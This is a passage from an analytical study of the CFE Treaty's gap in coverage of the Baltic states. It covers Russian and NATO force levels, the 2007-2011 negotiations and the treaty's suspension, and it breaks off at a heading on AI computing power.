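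Lachowski also expected Russia to insist that NATO's overall limits stay the same after enlargement. Article XVIII did not require this, and the adapted treaty had no limit for NATO as a whole, but the allies could have agreed to it without much difficulty. Under the adapted treaty, the 19 members at the time could hold 19,096 tanks. They held 13,680 on 1 January 2003, according to SIPRI, which was 5,416 below their combined national ceilings. They could have lowered those ceilings by 500 to make room for the Baltic states' ceilings without scrapping any tanks.

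### Lachowski's three scenarios

Lachowski described three ways the Baltic states' accession might go, depending mostly on Russia's behaviour. In his hard-line scenario, Russia would threaten countermeasures unless the three states joined the adapted treaty before joining NATO. It would want their forces frozen or cut almost to the point of demilitarisation, inside a special zone with stricter rules than Russia accepted for itself. They would have to promise not to build the bases and depots that large allied forces would need. NATO's 1997 promise of restraint might become legally binding, and aircraft near the Russian border would be limited. He thought this outcome was unrealistic, but that Russia might open negotiations with these demands.

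In Lachowski's optimistic scenario, Russia would apply the adapted treaty generously to the Baltic states, in keeping with President Putin's friendlier policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Lachowski considered this unlikely even if the three states joined early as a gesture of goodwill.

Lachowski recommended a moderate scenario, in which the Baltic states joined the treaty after NATO or at almost the same time. NATO would repeat its promise of restraint. The new ceilings would be higher than the three states' current forces but close to the lowest held by existing parties, with some room for reinforcements. The Baltic states could build military infrastructure as long as they were open about it. In return for any flank limits on them, Russia and Belarus would accept limits in neighbouring regions, and the parties would review Kaliningrad, where Lachowski estimated that Russia was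 entitled to keep about 15,000 heavy ground weapons.

Parts of the moderate scenario happened. NATO had already renewed its promise in October 2002, and the Baltic states joined the alliance first. Russia complained but took no serious countermeasures at the time, so the central threat in the hard-line scenario was not carried out.

The assumption that failed most completely was that the adapted treaty would soon be in force. The moderate and optimistic scenarios shared it, and Lachowski generally expected it to hold, writing that "the prospects for success are good". He saw Russia's failure to keep its commitments as the main obstacle, but believed Russia was working to remove it, partly to bring the Baltic states under the treaty. Russia did return to its flank limits, but the allies were also waiting for the withdrawals from Georgia and Moldova. No Baltic government could have sped up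 those withdrawals by being more flexible about its own ceilings.

Russia suspended the CFE Treaty five years after Lachowski thought it was no longer inclined to make arms control treaties conditional on Western behaviour. In a statement of 12 December 2007, it blamed the NATO countries for keeping the adapted treaty out of force for eight years with "far-fetched demands" (OSCE 2007).

His hope that Russia would accept matching limits on its own side of the border is harder to judge, because the parties never negotiated Baltic ceilings. Little in Russia's later proposals supports it.

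The hard-line scenario came closest to what Russia asked for in its draft agreements of 2009 and 2021. Lachowski had imagined such demands as an opening position that Russia would bargain down. Instead, Russia made its most extreme demands after years without any bargaining over Baltic accession.

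## How many forces the uncovered area held

When Russian officials complained of a "legal black hole" in 2002, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had three tanks between them, and NATO had no troops there. Russia worried about what NATO might send. The gap's military importance depends on which forces were already there, which ones NATO could lawfully have added, and how quickly those could have arrived. Officials on both sides often failed to distinguish between these questions.

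### What was there

No single source covers the whole period, so the table combines several. The 2002 figures are from Lachowski, whose Estonian data are a year older. For 2007, the figure for the Baltic armies is General Baluyevsky's claim, and the Kaliningrad figure is a rough one for 2008 from the Warsaw Institute, a Polish think tank. The Russian troop numbers for about 2014 are totals for the units listed in *Everything You Wanted to Know About Russian Troop Locations*, from ERR News, part of Estonia's public broadcaster. Most of the 2017 figures come from *Assessing the Conventional Force Imbalance in Europe*, by Boston, Johnson and colleagues for the American research institute RAND. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

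| Year | Baltic states' own forces | Allied forces in the Baltic states | Russian forces in Kaliningrad | Russian forces in Pskov and the Leningrad district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 3 tanks, 76 armoured combat vehicles, 114 artillery pieces | None | 811 tanks, 865 armoured combat vehicles, 345 artillery pieces | 320 tanks, 103 armoured combat vehicles, 690 artillery pieces |
| 2007 | 431 armoured vehicles, 320 heavy guns (Russian claim) | 4 fighter aircraft | About 900 tanks (2008) | – |
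| 2014 | Mostly light infantry | 4 fighter aircraft, then American companies from spring | 7,600–8,300 troops in three units | 13,000–14,000 troops in four units |
| 2017 | 18,600 troops in combat units, no tanks | 3 battlegroups with about 3,000 troops and 42 tanks | About 40 tanks | 757 tanks, but in the whole Western Military District |
| 2022 | – | 3 battlegroups, growing after February | A motor rifle division, new in 2020 | – |
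| 2026 | – | In Lithuania, about 2,000 people in the German brigade by year-end and about 1,000 American troops | – | – |

In 2002 Russia had about 3,100 heavy ground weapons in Kaliningrad and the Leningrad district, sixteen times as many as the three Baltic states. The true ratio may have been higher, because the count of 103 armoured combat vehicles looks low for a district with an airborne division at Pskov and may not include that division.

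The Baltic air forces had no combat aircraft, so from 2004 the allies took turns patrolling the three countries' airspace with four fighters, a mission called Baltic Air Policing. In *Strengthening the Strategic Balance in the Baltic Sea Area*, the Estonian analysts Stoicescu and Praks (2016) describe the allied presence over the next ten years as almost non-existent apart from those four aircraft. So when Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, NATO had put no tank units in the area Russia was complaining about.

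The number of Russian tanks in Kaliningrad fell sharply. Russia had just over 10,000 troops there, according to 2010 data reported by ICDS (2016), a defence think tank in Tallinn. Their main ground units were two brigades and a regiment, while Poland alone kept a division across the border. By January 2019 the exclave had one battalion with 40 tanks and a new regiment that had received about 30 more, according to *Russia increases number of tanks in Kaliningrad* (Nielsen, 2019). That is less than a tenth of the 811 tanks that Lachowski listed. Fighting strength probably fell by less, because the older figure may include tanks in storage and Lachowski already described the arsenal as ageing. Even so, Russia would probably not have given up so many tanks if its general staff had expected an attack from Lithuania.

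The first allied ground troops came in 2014, when the US Army began rotating companies through the three Baltic states for training. In 2017 NATO added a multinational battlegroup in each. Britain led the one in Estonia, with French and Danish support, and Germany planned to send 400 to 600 soldiers and battle tanks to Lithuania, The Independent reported. Canada led the one in Latvia.

Boston and colleagues put NATO's tanks in 2017 at 129, but only 42 of these belonged to the battlegroups, assuming one tank company in each. The other 87 belonged to an American brigade that would have had to move in from Poland. Russia had 757 tanks in its Western Military District, excluding Kaliningrad, though this district was much larger than the old Leningrad one and included the Moscow region. The imbalance in artillery was greater, with 342 Russian self-propelled howitzers against NATO's 32, and 270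 Russian rocket launchers against none.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO agreed that its battlegroups could grow into brigades where necessary. Germany went further and decided to station an armoured brigade permanently in Lithuania. It plans to send 4,800 soldiers and 200 civilians, according to ABC News' *Germany prepares to deploy almost 5,000 troops in Lithuania next year* (2026). The brigade is still well short of that. Daily Baltic's *Germany plans to move most brigade troops to Lithuania in 2027* (2026) gives a forecast of about 2,000 soldiers and civilians by the end of 2026, with most of the rest due in the second half of 2027. In November the Lithuanian news site 15min reported that Germany had finished forming the brigade's units (*Bundesveras baigė formuoti Lietuvoje dislokuojamą brigadą*), though apparently they were not yet fully staffed.

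Allied numbers have also fallen at times. More than 1,000 American troops left Lithuania in June 2026, and the country had no sizeable American combat force for several months, until a new rotation of about 1,000 arrived.

The 2017 ratios are a poor guide to the balance in 2026, because the war in Ukraine has absorbed so much of the Russian army. Baev (2023) judged that Russia was short of forces and could not rebuild its superiority in the Baltic region, or even reach a rough balance with NATO there. The Baltic states are also spending far more on defence. In 2016 Latvia and Lithuania each spent less than 1.5 percent of GDP. Estonia and Lithuania now plan to spend 5 percent or more from 2026, according to ICDS's *NATO's New Defence Spending Target* (2026). New equipment takes time to buy and deliver, though, and RFE/RL's *Baltic States Arm For Russian Threat As Leaked Letter Shows Growing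 Fears* describes delayed projects and gaps in all three countries' capabilities.

### What NATO could lawfully have sent

After March 2004, the CFE Treaty would not have stopped NATO from parking every tank it had in Europe in Estonia. That maximum is too absurd to be of much use. It makes more sense to compare the forces NATO did send with the ceilings the three states might have had under the adapted treaty. Bolving's proposal would have allowed 650 tanks on their territory. The 129 tanks of 2017 come to a fifth of that, even with the American brigade included. (Under Russia's 2009 draft, by contrast, the battlegroups' 42 tanks would have been one too many, if the limit of 41 applied to all the new members together.)

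NATO could even have sent the force that Western analysts were calling for. In war games published in 2016, RAND found that about seven brigades, three of them heavy, could prevent Russia from quickly overrunning the Baltic states. By the adapted treaty's measure, three heavy brigades would have had 459 tanks, well below 650.

Bolving's limits on armoured combat vehicles would have been tighter. The proposed ceiling for Lithuanian territory was 300, and Lithuania had 53 of its own in 2002. One full allied brigade, which has 241 by the same measure, would have brought the total to 294. Lithuania has since enlarged its army, so a permanent German brigade might well have needed a higher ceiling, which was hard to obtain. Accession would therefore have had little effect on NATO's deployments up to 2022, but it could have made the current one harder.

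### How fast the forces could have arrived

Aircraft could have arrived first. Baltic airfields are a short flight from St Petersburg, and in July 2002 Sergei Ivanov warned that Russia might react if the three states built airfields and military planes started flying 200 km from the city. Boston and colleagues count 5,457 modern combat aircraft for NATO worldwide and 1,251 for Russia, but they stress that Russian air defences would have made it dangerous to use most of NATO's aircraft near the border.

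Baltic accession would have done least to limit aircraft, the forces that NATO could move fastest. The adapted treaty had no territorial ceilings for aircraft, so if Estonia had joined, its allies could still have based any number there, as long as each stayed within its own national ceiling for Europe.

Heavy ground forces were much slower, and NATO had fewer of them nearby each year. The United States had about 5,000 tanks in Germany in 1990 and none by 2014. Germany itself had 244 active tanks in 2017, of which fewer than 100 were reportedly ready for use. Boston and colleagues give these estimates for reinforcement:

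| Force | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Most of NATO's rapid reaction force | 7 days from the order |
| One heavy brigade each from Britain, France and Germany | A month or two |
| About 150,000 Russian personnel for a large joint campaign | Weeks |
| A comparable American force from across the Atlantic | Months |

If each of the three European brigades had brought as many tanks as the American one, NATO would have had about 390 in the region after a month or two, only half as many as Russia had in its Western Military District before reinforcing it. The units that could have come sooner were mostly light. According to War on the Rocks' *Outnumbered, Outranged, and Outgunned*, NATO could have sent parts of three airborne brigades, one brigade of wheeled armoured vehicles and one armoured brigade with a few days' warning, but Russia would still have begun with seven times as many tanks.

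Troops coming by land from Poland would also have had to travel 600 to 1,000 km, passing through a corridor about 70 km wide between Kaliningrad and Belarus. *Sub-Regional Arms Control for the Baltics* (Richter 2016) describes this route.

In 2019 Russia and the NATO states each feared that the other might quickly build up forces in the Baltic region, according to the European Leadership Network's *Outlines for future conventional arms control in Europe* (2019). On these figures, NATO's fear was much better founded. Russia could reasonably answer that NATO would prevail in a longer buildup because its combined economy was far larger. But a longer buildup would give warning, and Russia could have moved its own units to the border well before NATO's heavy brigades arrived.

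Permanent stationing has been slower still. No treaty limit has constrained Germany in Lithuania, but it does not expect to have a fully combat-ready brigade there until the end of 2027, so Russian observers in Kaliningrad will have had years of notice. Banser (2026) reports in *Germany struggles to recruit personnel for its Lithuania brigade* that Germany has had trouble finding people to go, and in September Defence Minister Boris Pistorius ordered compulsory postings, according to the Walsroder Zeitung. The second phase of the brigade's base at Rūdninkai alone will cost an estimated 1.33 billion euros.

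### What the two sides could see

Without CFE inspections, Russia could still find out what forces were in the Baltic states in several ways, mainly through the Vienna Document, under which each country reports its forces every year. Richter explains that each country must also accept up to three inspections a year, as well as evaluation visits to military units, one a year in each Baltic state and two in Russia. These quotas are small, and the rules on exercises are weak. A country must announce an exercise only if at least 9,000 troops take part, and invite observers only if at least 13,000 do, so an allied brigade could normally have trained in Estonia without an announcement or observers.

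Russia used the Vienna Document's loopholes more than NATO did, at least on land. The document requires 42 days' notice of a large exercise unless the troops taking part get no advance warning. According to American sources cited by Richter, Russia's unannounced exercises in its western district involved up to 150,000 personnel.

Lithuania had a better arrangement with Russia. In January 2001 the two countries agreed to exchange data on forces in Lithuania and Kaliningrad in the CFE Treaty's format, and to allow one extra evaluation visit each way. Russia was therefore receiving CFE-style reports from one of the three Baltic states when Ivanov complained about a "black hole" there. Belarus made similar deals with Lithuania in 2001 and Latvia in 2004. The Treaty on Open Skies also allowed up to 42 observation flights a year over Russia and Belarus together, and one a year over each Baltic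 state.

These arrangements did not limit forces, but they made a secret build-up much harder. Richter reports that, up to 2016, inspectors and observation flights under these arrangements found no additional combat forces or unusual activity in Pskov or Kaliningrad. He was surprised that diplomats in Vienna made so little use of these findings when they discussed the tensions in the region.

They broke down one at a time:

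- In 2008 Russia stopped the CFE-format exchange with Lithuania, after suspending the treaty itself.
- In April 2014 it cancelled the extra visits, after Lithuania had supported Kyiv.
- The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.
- In March 2023 Russia confirmed that it no longer supplied data under the Vienna Document.

Efforts to modernise the Vienna Document had failed by then. NATO states made detailed proposals, but Russia wanted progress on conventional arms control first. In 2020 Kacprzyk and Kulesa suggested in *Dilemmas of Arms Control* that the countries in the region could win Russia over by discussing some Russian ideas on transparency, while still pressing it over its lack of reciprocity.

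Russia ended most of these arrangements itself, including the one that gave it the best information about Lithuania's forces. This suggests that it did not badly need to know what forces the uncovered area held. It may have thought satellites and spies were enough, or it may have cared more about keeping inspectors out of Kaliningrad.

### Finland and the longer border

When Finland joined NATO in April 2023, it added about 1,340 km to Russia's land border with NATO members outside the CFE Treaty. The three Baltic states' borders with Russia total roughly 900 km, so the uncovered border grew to about two and a half times its previous length.

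Finland had stayed outside the treaty for quite different reasons from Estonia's. Lachowski explains that Finland relied on mobilising reservists and on small, scattered weapons stores, which it feared CFE inspections would expose. It was happy, though, with the treaty's limits on Russian forces across the border. In 2000 Finland and Russia agreed to one extra evaluation visit a year in each direction, an arrangement still in place in 2016.

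Finland's guns had no treaty ceiling before 2023 either, but they became part of a coverage gap only when Finland joined NATO that year. This suggests that Russia's concern was never really about the missing ceiling. Finland's army would now fight alongside NATO's, and allied forces could join it in Finland. Russia could not add much to its own side in reply, at least for a while, because it was short of troops and had a much longer border with NATO to cover.

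### Whether the build-up proves Russia right

Russia implied in its complaint that NATO would one day use its freedom to station heavy forces beside the border, and NATO has stationed them there since 2017.

Some of the evidence supports Russia's account. Richter wrote in 2016 that Western fears for the Baltic states were not based on any Russian build-up there beyond the forces present since 2004. NATO was therefore about to reinforce a region where its own inspectors had found nothing new. Russian officials saw the reinforcement as part of a wider campaign to punish Russia over Ukraine. In 2020 Russia formed a new division in Kaliningrad with artillery and tank regiments, and the Baltic Fleet's commander said NATO had forced Russia to take "retaliatory measures" (The Moscow Times, 2020).

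But the order of events fits the other explanation better. For ten years NATO had complete legal freedom in the Baltic states, but it sent only four aircraft. It began holding small exercises there, and rather slowly planning their defence, only after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. In 2012 and 2013 the United States disbanded its last two heavy brigades in Germany. The American companies came after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO decided on the battlegroups in 2016 while the war in eastern Ukraine continued, and the German brigade followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

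Russia could object, with some justification, that NATO held back because it was busy in Afghanistan, not because it was keeping its word. Boston and colleagues describe how Western armies retrained and re-equipped for lighter operations in those years, so the decade of restraint is weaker evidence of NATO's intentions than it seems. But Russia's account still doesn't explain why the troops arrived when they did.

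Russia did not need a local build-up to be dangerous either. RAND's 2016 study found that forces Russia could assemble at short notice could reach Riga and Tallinn within three days. Russia had those forces before 2014, but Crimea changed what its neighbours thought it might do with them. Richter considered an attack implausible because Russia would be risking war with the whole alliance for a small gain. Russia had also begun strengthening its missile forces in the region before any allied ground troops arrived. According to ICDS (2014), new Iskander missile brigades became operational near Estonia in 2012 and in Kaliningrad in 2013. The CFE Treaty would not have limited them, because its definition of artillery did not include ballistic missiles.

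Russia was right that the treaty did not limit forces in the Baltic states, but mostly wrong about why NATO built up its forces there. Russia's attacks on Georgia and Ukraine explain the build-up better than the lack of ceilings does. Without those attacks, NATO would probably still have had little more than four fighters in the Baltic states. The strongest point in Russia's favour is that NATO's restraint lasted only as long as member governments thought Russia was not a threat.

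## Attempts to bring the uncovered states in, and the end of the treaty

In 2007 Russia was demanding that the Baltic states come under CFE limits, NATO supported this, and the three governments repeated that they would join the adapted treaty. Even so, negotiations on Baltic ceilings never began. In 2007–2008 and again in 2010–2011, diplomats discussed arrangements that might have led to such negotiations, but both attempts broke down mainly over other disputes.

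### The June 2007 conference

According to Eurasia Daily Monitor, Western governments expected a fairly simple bargain at the extraordinary conference in Vienna, in which Russia would demand ratification of the adapted treaty and the allies would look for a creative way around the Russian troops still in Moldova. The Baltic states might then be able to join. Instead, Anatoly Antonov presented six complaints and a timetable of demands running to October 2008.

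The two sides' drafts were closer on accession than on most other subjects. Under Russia's plan, the western group would have made room for Baltic equipment within its group ceilings by 1 January 2008, two months before the three states were to join. Lachowski reports that NATO proposed three further meetings, beginning with an informal one that autumn on the treaty's future and possible accession procedures. Belarus sympathised with Russia but did not threaten to suspend the treaty, and suggested applying the adapted treaty provisionally.

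Wilcox suspects that Russia called the conference largely as a formality, because it was already giving up on the treaty. Russian officials did not seem surprised when the conference failed. But Russia kept negotiating, with interruptions, for almost four more years, which would be odd if it had already made up its mind. Wilcox also suggests that the foreign ministry was losing influence to the armed forces. This may explain the contradiction, since the diplomats may still have wanted a deal after the generals had stopped caring about one.

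### What NATO offered on accession

Between July and September 2007 the United States worked out a compromise in consultation with its allies and Russia. NATO countries would move ahead with ratification while Russia carried out agreed steps in Georgia and Moldova. This was a concession, since NATO had insisted that Russia meet its Istanbul commitments first.

American diplomats presented the plan at an informal meeting in Bad Saarow, Germany, that autumn. The 30 parties attended, and so did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia, the four NATO members then outside the treaty. The allies published an outline of the plan, which they called the parallel actions package, in NATO's *NAC Statement on CFE* on 28 March 2008. Three of the steps would have followed as soon as NATO and Russia agreed on the package, and affected the coverage gap:

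- The NATO members outside the treaty would publicly repeat that they were ready to request accession once the adapted treaty was in force. After consulting their allies, they would be "open to discussions" with all the parties, including Russia, on the conditions.
- NATO and Russia would develop a definition of substantial combat forces.
- NATO and Russia would urge all the parties to observe the adapted treaty's ceilings before it entered into force.

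The offer of discussions went further than NATO's earlier position, because Russia could have started talking to Estonia about Estonia's ceilings before the adapted treaty was in force. Observing the ceilings early would not have limited forces in the four states outside the treaty, since they had no ceilings to observe. Until those states joined, the definition of substantial combat forces would have been the only new restriction on allied troops in the Baltic states.

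Russia saw some promise in the statement, according to Wilcox, but objected to the steps on Georgia and Moldova. The allies decided in May 2008 to hold to their offer and wait, as a leaked US State Department cable (2008) records. The talks had made little progress by August, when Russia's war with Georgia interrupted them.

Antonov gave his fullest response to the package that December, in a meeting of more than five hours in Geneva with Daniel Fried, the US assistant secretary of state for Europe. A leaked US State Department cable on the meeting summarises his main complaint as "Russian actions for NATO promises". He wanted the package to set out the terms on which the Baltic states would join. The Americans wanted to leave those terms to the formal accession process, after the adapted treaty had entered into force.

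By then the two sides were arguing mostly about when to settle the terms of Baltic accession. Antonov had a fair point that being open to discussions is a weak commitment, but negotiators could probably have settled this difference, for example by having the three Baltic governments announce the ceilings they intended to request. When Antonov complained about NATO's deployments in the Baltic states, the Americans replied that these amounted to four aircraft.

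### The obstacles in 2008 and 2009

The flank zone was much harder to settle. In May 2008 General Yuri Baluyevsky, who was about to retire as chief of the General Staff, suggested that Russia end its suspension in return for having all of its territory in the area of application treated as flank territory. *Russia Confidential* (2011), a paper from the Russian think tank PIR Center, says Russia wanted the restrictions lifted only on its own territory.

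Fried told Antonov that Baluyevsky's plan would keep flank limits for every other country concerned, including the Baltic states, but abolish them for Russia. Russia's flank limit would have become its overall ceiling for the area, so in theory it could have put its entire European force in the North Caucasus. Antonov asked Fried to tell the incoming Obama administration that "there will never be a deal on CFE" unless the limits on where Russia could put forces inside its own territory were eliminated. He attributed this position to Vladimir Putin's strong personal views.

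The Americans thought countries such as Turkey could not ratify the adapted treaty if a side deal had already changed one of its main limits. Turkey was at least as firm as Russia. At a NATO meeting in early 2009, its delegate said he could not go home if the allies gave any hint of abandoning their position, according to another leaked US State Department cable (2009).

The one sign of flexibility in Geneva was that Antonov's team was willing, for the first time, to discuss replacing the legal flank limits with political promises. Antonov also thought Russia would probably keep its 1999 promises of restraint in Pskov and Kaliningrad even without the limits. The Americans expected Turkey and several other allies to reject such an exchange. The Baltic states might well have disliked it too, because only a Russian promise would have replaced the limits next door.

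The war had also made Georgia a bigger obstacle. Fried said that before August 2008 the only outstanding issue there was the Russian base at Gudauta. Afterwards, Russia recognised two Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states and announced plans to keep troops in both.

In Geneva the Americans presented a proposal they had agreed on with Georgia. Russia would withdraw its tanks and other treaty-limited equipment from the two regions, accept an international presence at Gudauta, and allow monitoring of its forces there and in the North Caucasus. Georgia would accept comparable monitoring. Fried considered the proposal a major gain for Russia because it acknowledged that Russian troops would stay for a long time. Antonov asked, "Why should we do this? We didn't lose the war."

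Wilcox finds it ironic that Russia had created a grey zone in Abkhazia and South Ossetia much like the one it complained of in the Baltic states. Russia could bring heavy weapons into both regions without reporting them or allowing inspections. Unlike NATO's forces in the Baltic states, Russia's troops were in Georgia, a CFE party that did not want them there.

Russia proposed its own revision of the package in May 2009. According to a US State Department cable from that year, a Russian official named Kulbyakin told the OSCE that Russia's conditions still included concrete steps on accession by NATO's new members. But when American and Russian teams discussed the revision that June, they concentrated on provisional application, the flanks, Moldova and Georgia, according to the department's cable on the meeting.

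### Thirty-six states at one table

In 2010 the Obama administration, which had appointed Victoria Nuland as special envoy, tried a different approach. In June the allies proposed that governments first agree on a statement of principles to guide new negotiations. Six NATO members outside the treaty took part alongside its 30 parties. The six were the four that had been at Bad Saarow, plus Albania and Croatia. Diplomats called the format "at 36" or "30 + 6".

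The six could take part without acceding because the consultations were informal and separate from the treaty's procedures. Estonia did not have to accept any ceilings to attend, and no party had to approve its membership. If full negotiations had followed in the same format, the six could have helped write the new rules from the start. Under the adapted treaty's accession article, by contrast, the existing parties could have negotiated Estonia's terms without Estonia present.

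The format also avoided the old argument about whether Baltic accession or ratification should come first, since the states were discussing a new arrangement that none of them had yet joined. Wolfgang Zellner, an arms control specialist in Hamburg, wrote in *Conventional Arms Control in Europe: Is There a Last Chance?* (2012) that the format corrected the omission of the new allies "at a symbolic level". This fairly describes its military effect, because no limit applied to the six while the talks continued, but it perhaps undervalues what the Baltic governments gained. They now had a voice in the talks, whereas in 1996 the parties had changed the limits in Pskov without them.

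The states held about fifteen rounds of talks, mostly in Vienna. In December 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev told an OSCE summit that he hoped they could break the deadlock. Wilcox reports that by May 2011 every participant except Russia had agreed on the framework document.

The talks failed over two of the draft principles. One was host-nation consent to foreign forces, which the 1990 treaty already required. The other was transparency, meaning the military information that Russia would provide during the negotiations.

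Accounts differ on what Russia refused. Zellner writes that it accepted the principle of consent but not the added words "in its internationally recognized borders", which NATO countries wanted because of Georgia. Collina's *CFE Treaty Talks Stall* (2011) cites officials who said that Russia could not agree to the principle itself. An American official told Wilcox that Moscow wanted its own say over the presence of its forces in Georgia and Moldova.

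These versions can be reconciled. Russia maintained that its bases in Abkhazia and South Ossetia had the consent of the "states" that hosted them, so it could accept the general principle of consent as long as the text did not say that the two regions belonged to Georgia. This argument did not work for Moldova, because Russia had not recognised the breakaway region of Trans-Dniester as a state.

On transparency, Collina's sources said NATO wanted Russia to resume complying with the old treaty during the talks. Zellner mentions only additional transparency measures before negotiations opened. Mikhail Ulyanov, by then the foreign ministry's senior arms control official, later said that Russia would have had to share data and probably accept inspections, despite having suspended the treaty.

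Full compliance would have brought back the flank limits, which Russia had ruled out. A narrower request might have had a chance, because Antonov had hinted in 2008 that Russia might, under some conditions, resume exchanging information or receiving inspectors.

Each side also doubted the other's good faith. Wilcox's American source thought that the Russians, led by Antonov, enjoyed seeing how much they could get and were not very serious. Collina's sources said an agreement would require new instructions from senior Russian leaders, for whom the treaty was not a high priority. Ulyanov complained about the "notorious" chief American negotiator and blamed Georgia for insisting, with American support, on the wording about borders.

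Russia stopped the 2011 attempt in that it alone rejected the text, but the allies and Georgia must have known that Moscow would find the phrase about borders very hard to sign. Zellner recommended setting rules for the forces in the disputed regions without specifying whose territory they were on. He doubted that the US Senate would ratify such a treaty, so he suggested a political agreement. Georgia would probably have objected to that too. None of the accounts gives Baltic ceilings as a reason for the failure.

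### How much the Baltic gap contributed to the collapse

Most scholars put the main blame on other disputes. *From Capitol Hill to Istanbul* (Kühn 2009) traces the deadlock to the 1999 summit and NATO's refusal to ratify until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. In an article for Russia in Global Affairs, Kühn called NATO's insistence on the Istanbul commitments and the flank regime "no-goes" for Russia. Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, told RFE/RL that the 2010 effort "really foundered over the question of how to handle Georgia".

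Zellner gives the uncovered states more weight than these writers do. Like them, he puts NATO's linkage between ratification and the conflicts in Georgia and Moldova first among the causes, but his second cause is that the allies did less arms control with each enlargement. They signed the adapted treaty in 1999, the year three new members joined, but he writes that they made no such effort when they admitted three former Soviet republics in 2004. He overlooks the American assurance of October 2002 that NATO's promise of restraint covered future members, though that was a small gesture compared with the adapted treaty.

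Wilcox finds that the treaty had stopped serving Russia's purposes, partly because it did not restrain NATO's expansion, including NATO's activity in the Baltic states, but ultimately attributes Russia's exit to its wish to dominate its neighbours, increasingly by using its army. Graef argues that the main problem was that Russia and the West never agreed on Russia's place in Europe, and that the treaty lost its importance once this became clear.

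Russia's own behaviour suggests that coverage was a secondary concern. At its Bucharest summit in April 2008 NATO invited Albania and Croatia, neither of them a CFE party, and Wilcox found that neither Putin nor the Russian press remarked on this. Putin complained at the summit about the flank limits. He said he had asked President George W. Bush whether anyone could restrict the movement of American troops from California to Texas. (Albania and Croatia are a long way from Russia, so this says little about how Moscow felt about Estonia.)

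Lachowski reports that Khramchikhin, the Russian analyst who doubted that the treaty constrained Russia, also argued in 2007 that even the grey zones closer to Russia were not a serious enough problem to justify abandoning it.

Missile defence mainly affected the timing of Russia's move to suspend the treaty. According to Lachowski, Putin first proposed suspension in April 2007 partly in response to American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. Russian officials later tried to play down the connection. The subject came up again in the 36-state talks, where Wilcox's American source regarded it as a debating point. The CFE Treaty did not limit missile defences, so a deal on its rules could not have settled that dispute.

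The gap in the treaty's coverage was more a result of the deadlock than a cause of it. If Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted ceilings in 2007, Russia would still have objected to its flank limits, and NATO would still have wanted Russian troops out of Georgia and Moldova. Russia would probably have suspended the treaty anyway. But if the two sides had settled both disputes, the adapted treaty could have entered into force, and Russia and the Baltic states' own allies would have pressed them to keep their promise.

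The gap in coverage still made the treaty less valuable to Russia. The 1990 treaty could not limit the allied forces that Moscow worried about most in the north-west, so Russia gave up less by leaving. That is a good reason to count the gap as a cause of the treaty's collapse, but a much less important one than the disputes over Georgia, Moldova and the flanks.

### Sixteen years from suspension to withdrawal

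When Russia suspended the treaty on 12 December 2007, it stopped observing the limits, sending detailed data and accepting inspections. Six NATO governments lodged objections, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty record. Britain reserved the right to treat the suspension as an "unlawful, material breach". The NATO parties still kept to the treaty, and they continued to send Russia their data for four years.

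In November 2011, after a review conference in September had ended without agreement, the United States and Britain announced that they would no longer give Russia information or accept its inspectors under the treaty. They would still observe the numerical limits and carry out their duties toward the other parties. Wilcox suggests that some Russian commanders may have been quite satisfied with an arrangement that still limited NATO but not Russia.

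Russia left the Joint Consultative Group on 11 March 2015. Its delegate, Anton Mazur, said the meetings by then consisted of reading out the agenda and adjourning, and that Western states used the group only to press Russia to end its suspension. Ulyanov denied that the war in Ukraine had anything to do with the decision. Belarus agreed to look after Russia's interests in the group. Antonov said that "in legal terms we remain in the treaty."

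Russia gave notice of withdrawal from the CFE Treaty on 9 June 2023, after Finland joined NATO. NATO urged it to reconsider, but Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said at a conference of the parties on 29 June that the decision would not change. The withdrawal took effect on 7 November.

NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary", and each party then sent its own notice. The White House said this would remove restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises that no longer applied to Russia. Giveh and Kimball (2023) report in *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty* that states could still choose to follow some provisions, such as data exchange. Estonia and the other allies outside the treaty supported the decision but had no treaty obligations to suspend.

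The United States and most of its allies justified suspending the treaty by citing a fundamental change of circumstances, a recognised ground in the law of treaties. They pointed to the invasion of Ukraine and Russia's withdrawal. They chose suspension over withdrawal partly so that they could resume the treaty later. Russia could have accused the allies of inconsistency, because four of them had objected in 2007 and 2008 that the treaty contained no provision for suspension. But the allies' argument differed from Russia's, which had inferred a right to suspend from the right to withdraw.

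The table shows when the 29 remaining parties notified the Dutch government, as recorded by Verdragenbank.

| Parties | Date of notice of suspension |
|---|---|
| 18 NATO members | 6 November to 12 December 2023 |
| Georgia | 22 November 2023 |
| Turkey, Hungary, Poland and Spain | April to July 2024 |
| Moldova | 4 June 2024, to take effect 150 days later |
| Belarus | 30 October 2023 toward Poland and the Czech Republic, 12 June 2024 toward all parties |
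| Kazakhstan | 2 December 2025 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine | None listed |

Belarus suspended the treaty in two stages. In October 2023, it suspended the treaty toward Poland and the Czech Republic but promised to keep meeting its obligations to the other parties. Poland had stopped implementing the treaty toward Belarus that March because of Belarusian support for Russia's war, and Belarusian lawmakers said the Czech Republic had done the same in 2022. Poland objected to the Belarusian suspension. Belarus suspended the treaty completely in June 2024, after most of the other parties had done so.

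Kazakhstan waited much longer. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed its suspension decree on 17 November 2025, according to TASS's *Kazakhstan halts participation in CFE Treaty*.

Ukraine, Armenia and Azerbaijan are the three parties that have given no notice. Graef reports that Ukraine effectively stopped implementing the treaty when Russia invaded in February 2022. Armenia and Azerbaijan have long accused each other of breaking the treaty's limits.

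Russia is the only party that has formally withdrawn, so the others could in principle start applying the treaty again. But they would be reviving the 1990 text, which has no accession clause, so Estonia still could not join.

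## AI computing power in countries outside a limit: evidence and draft rules

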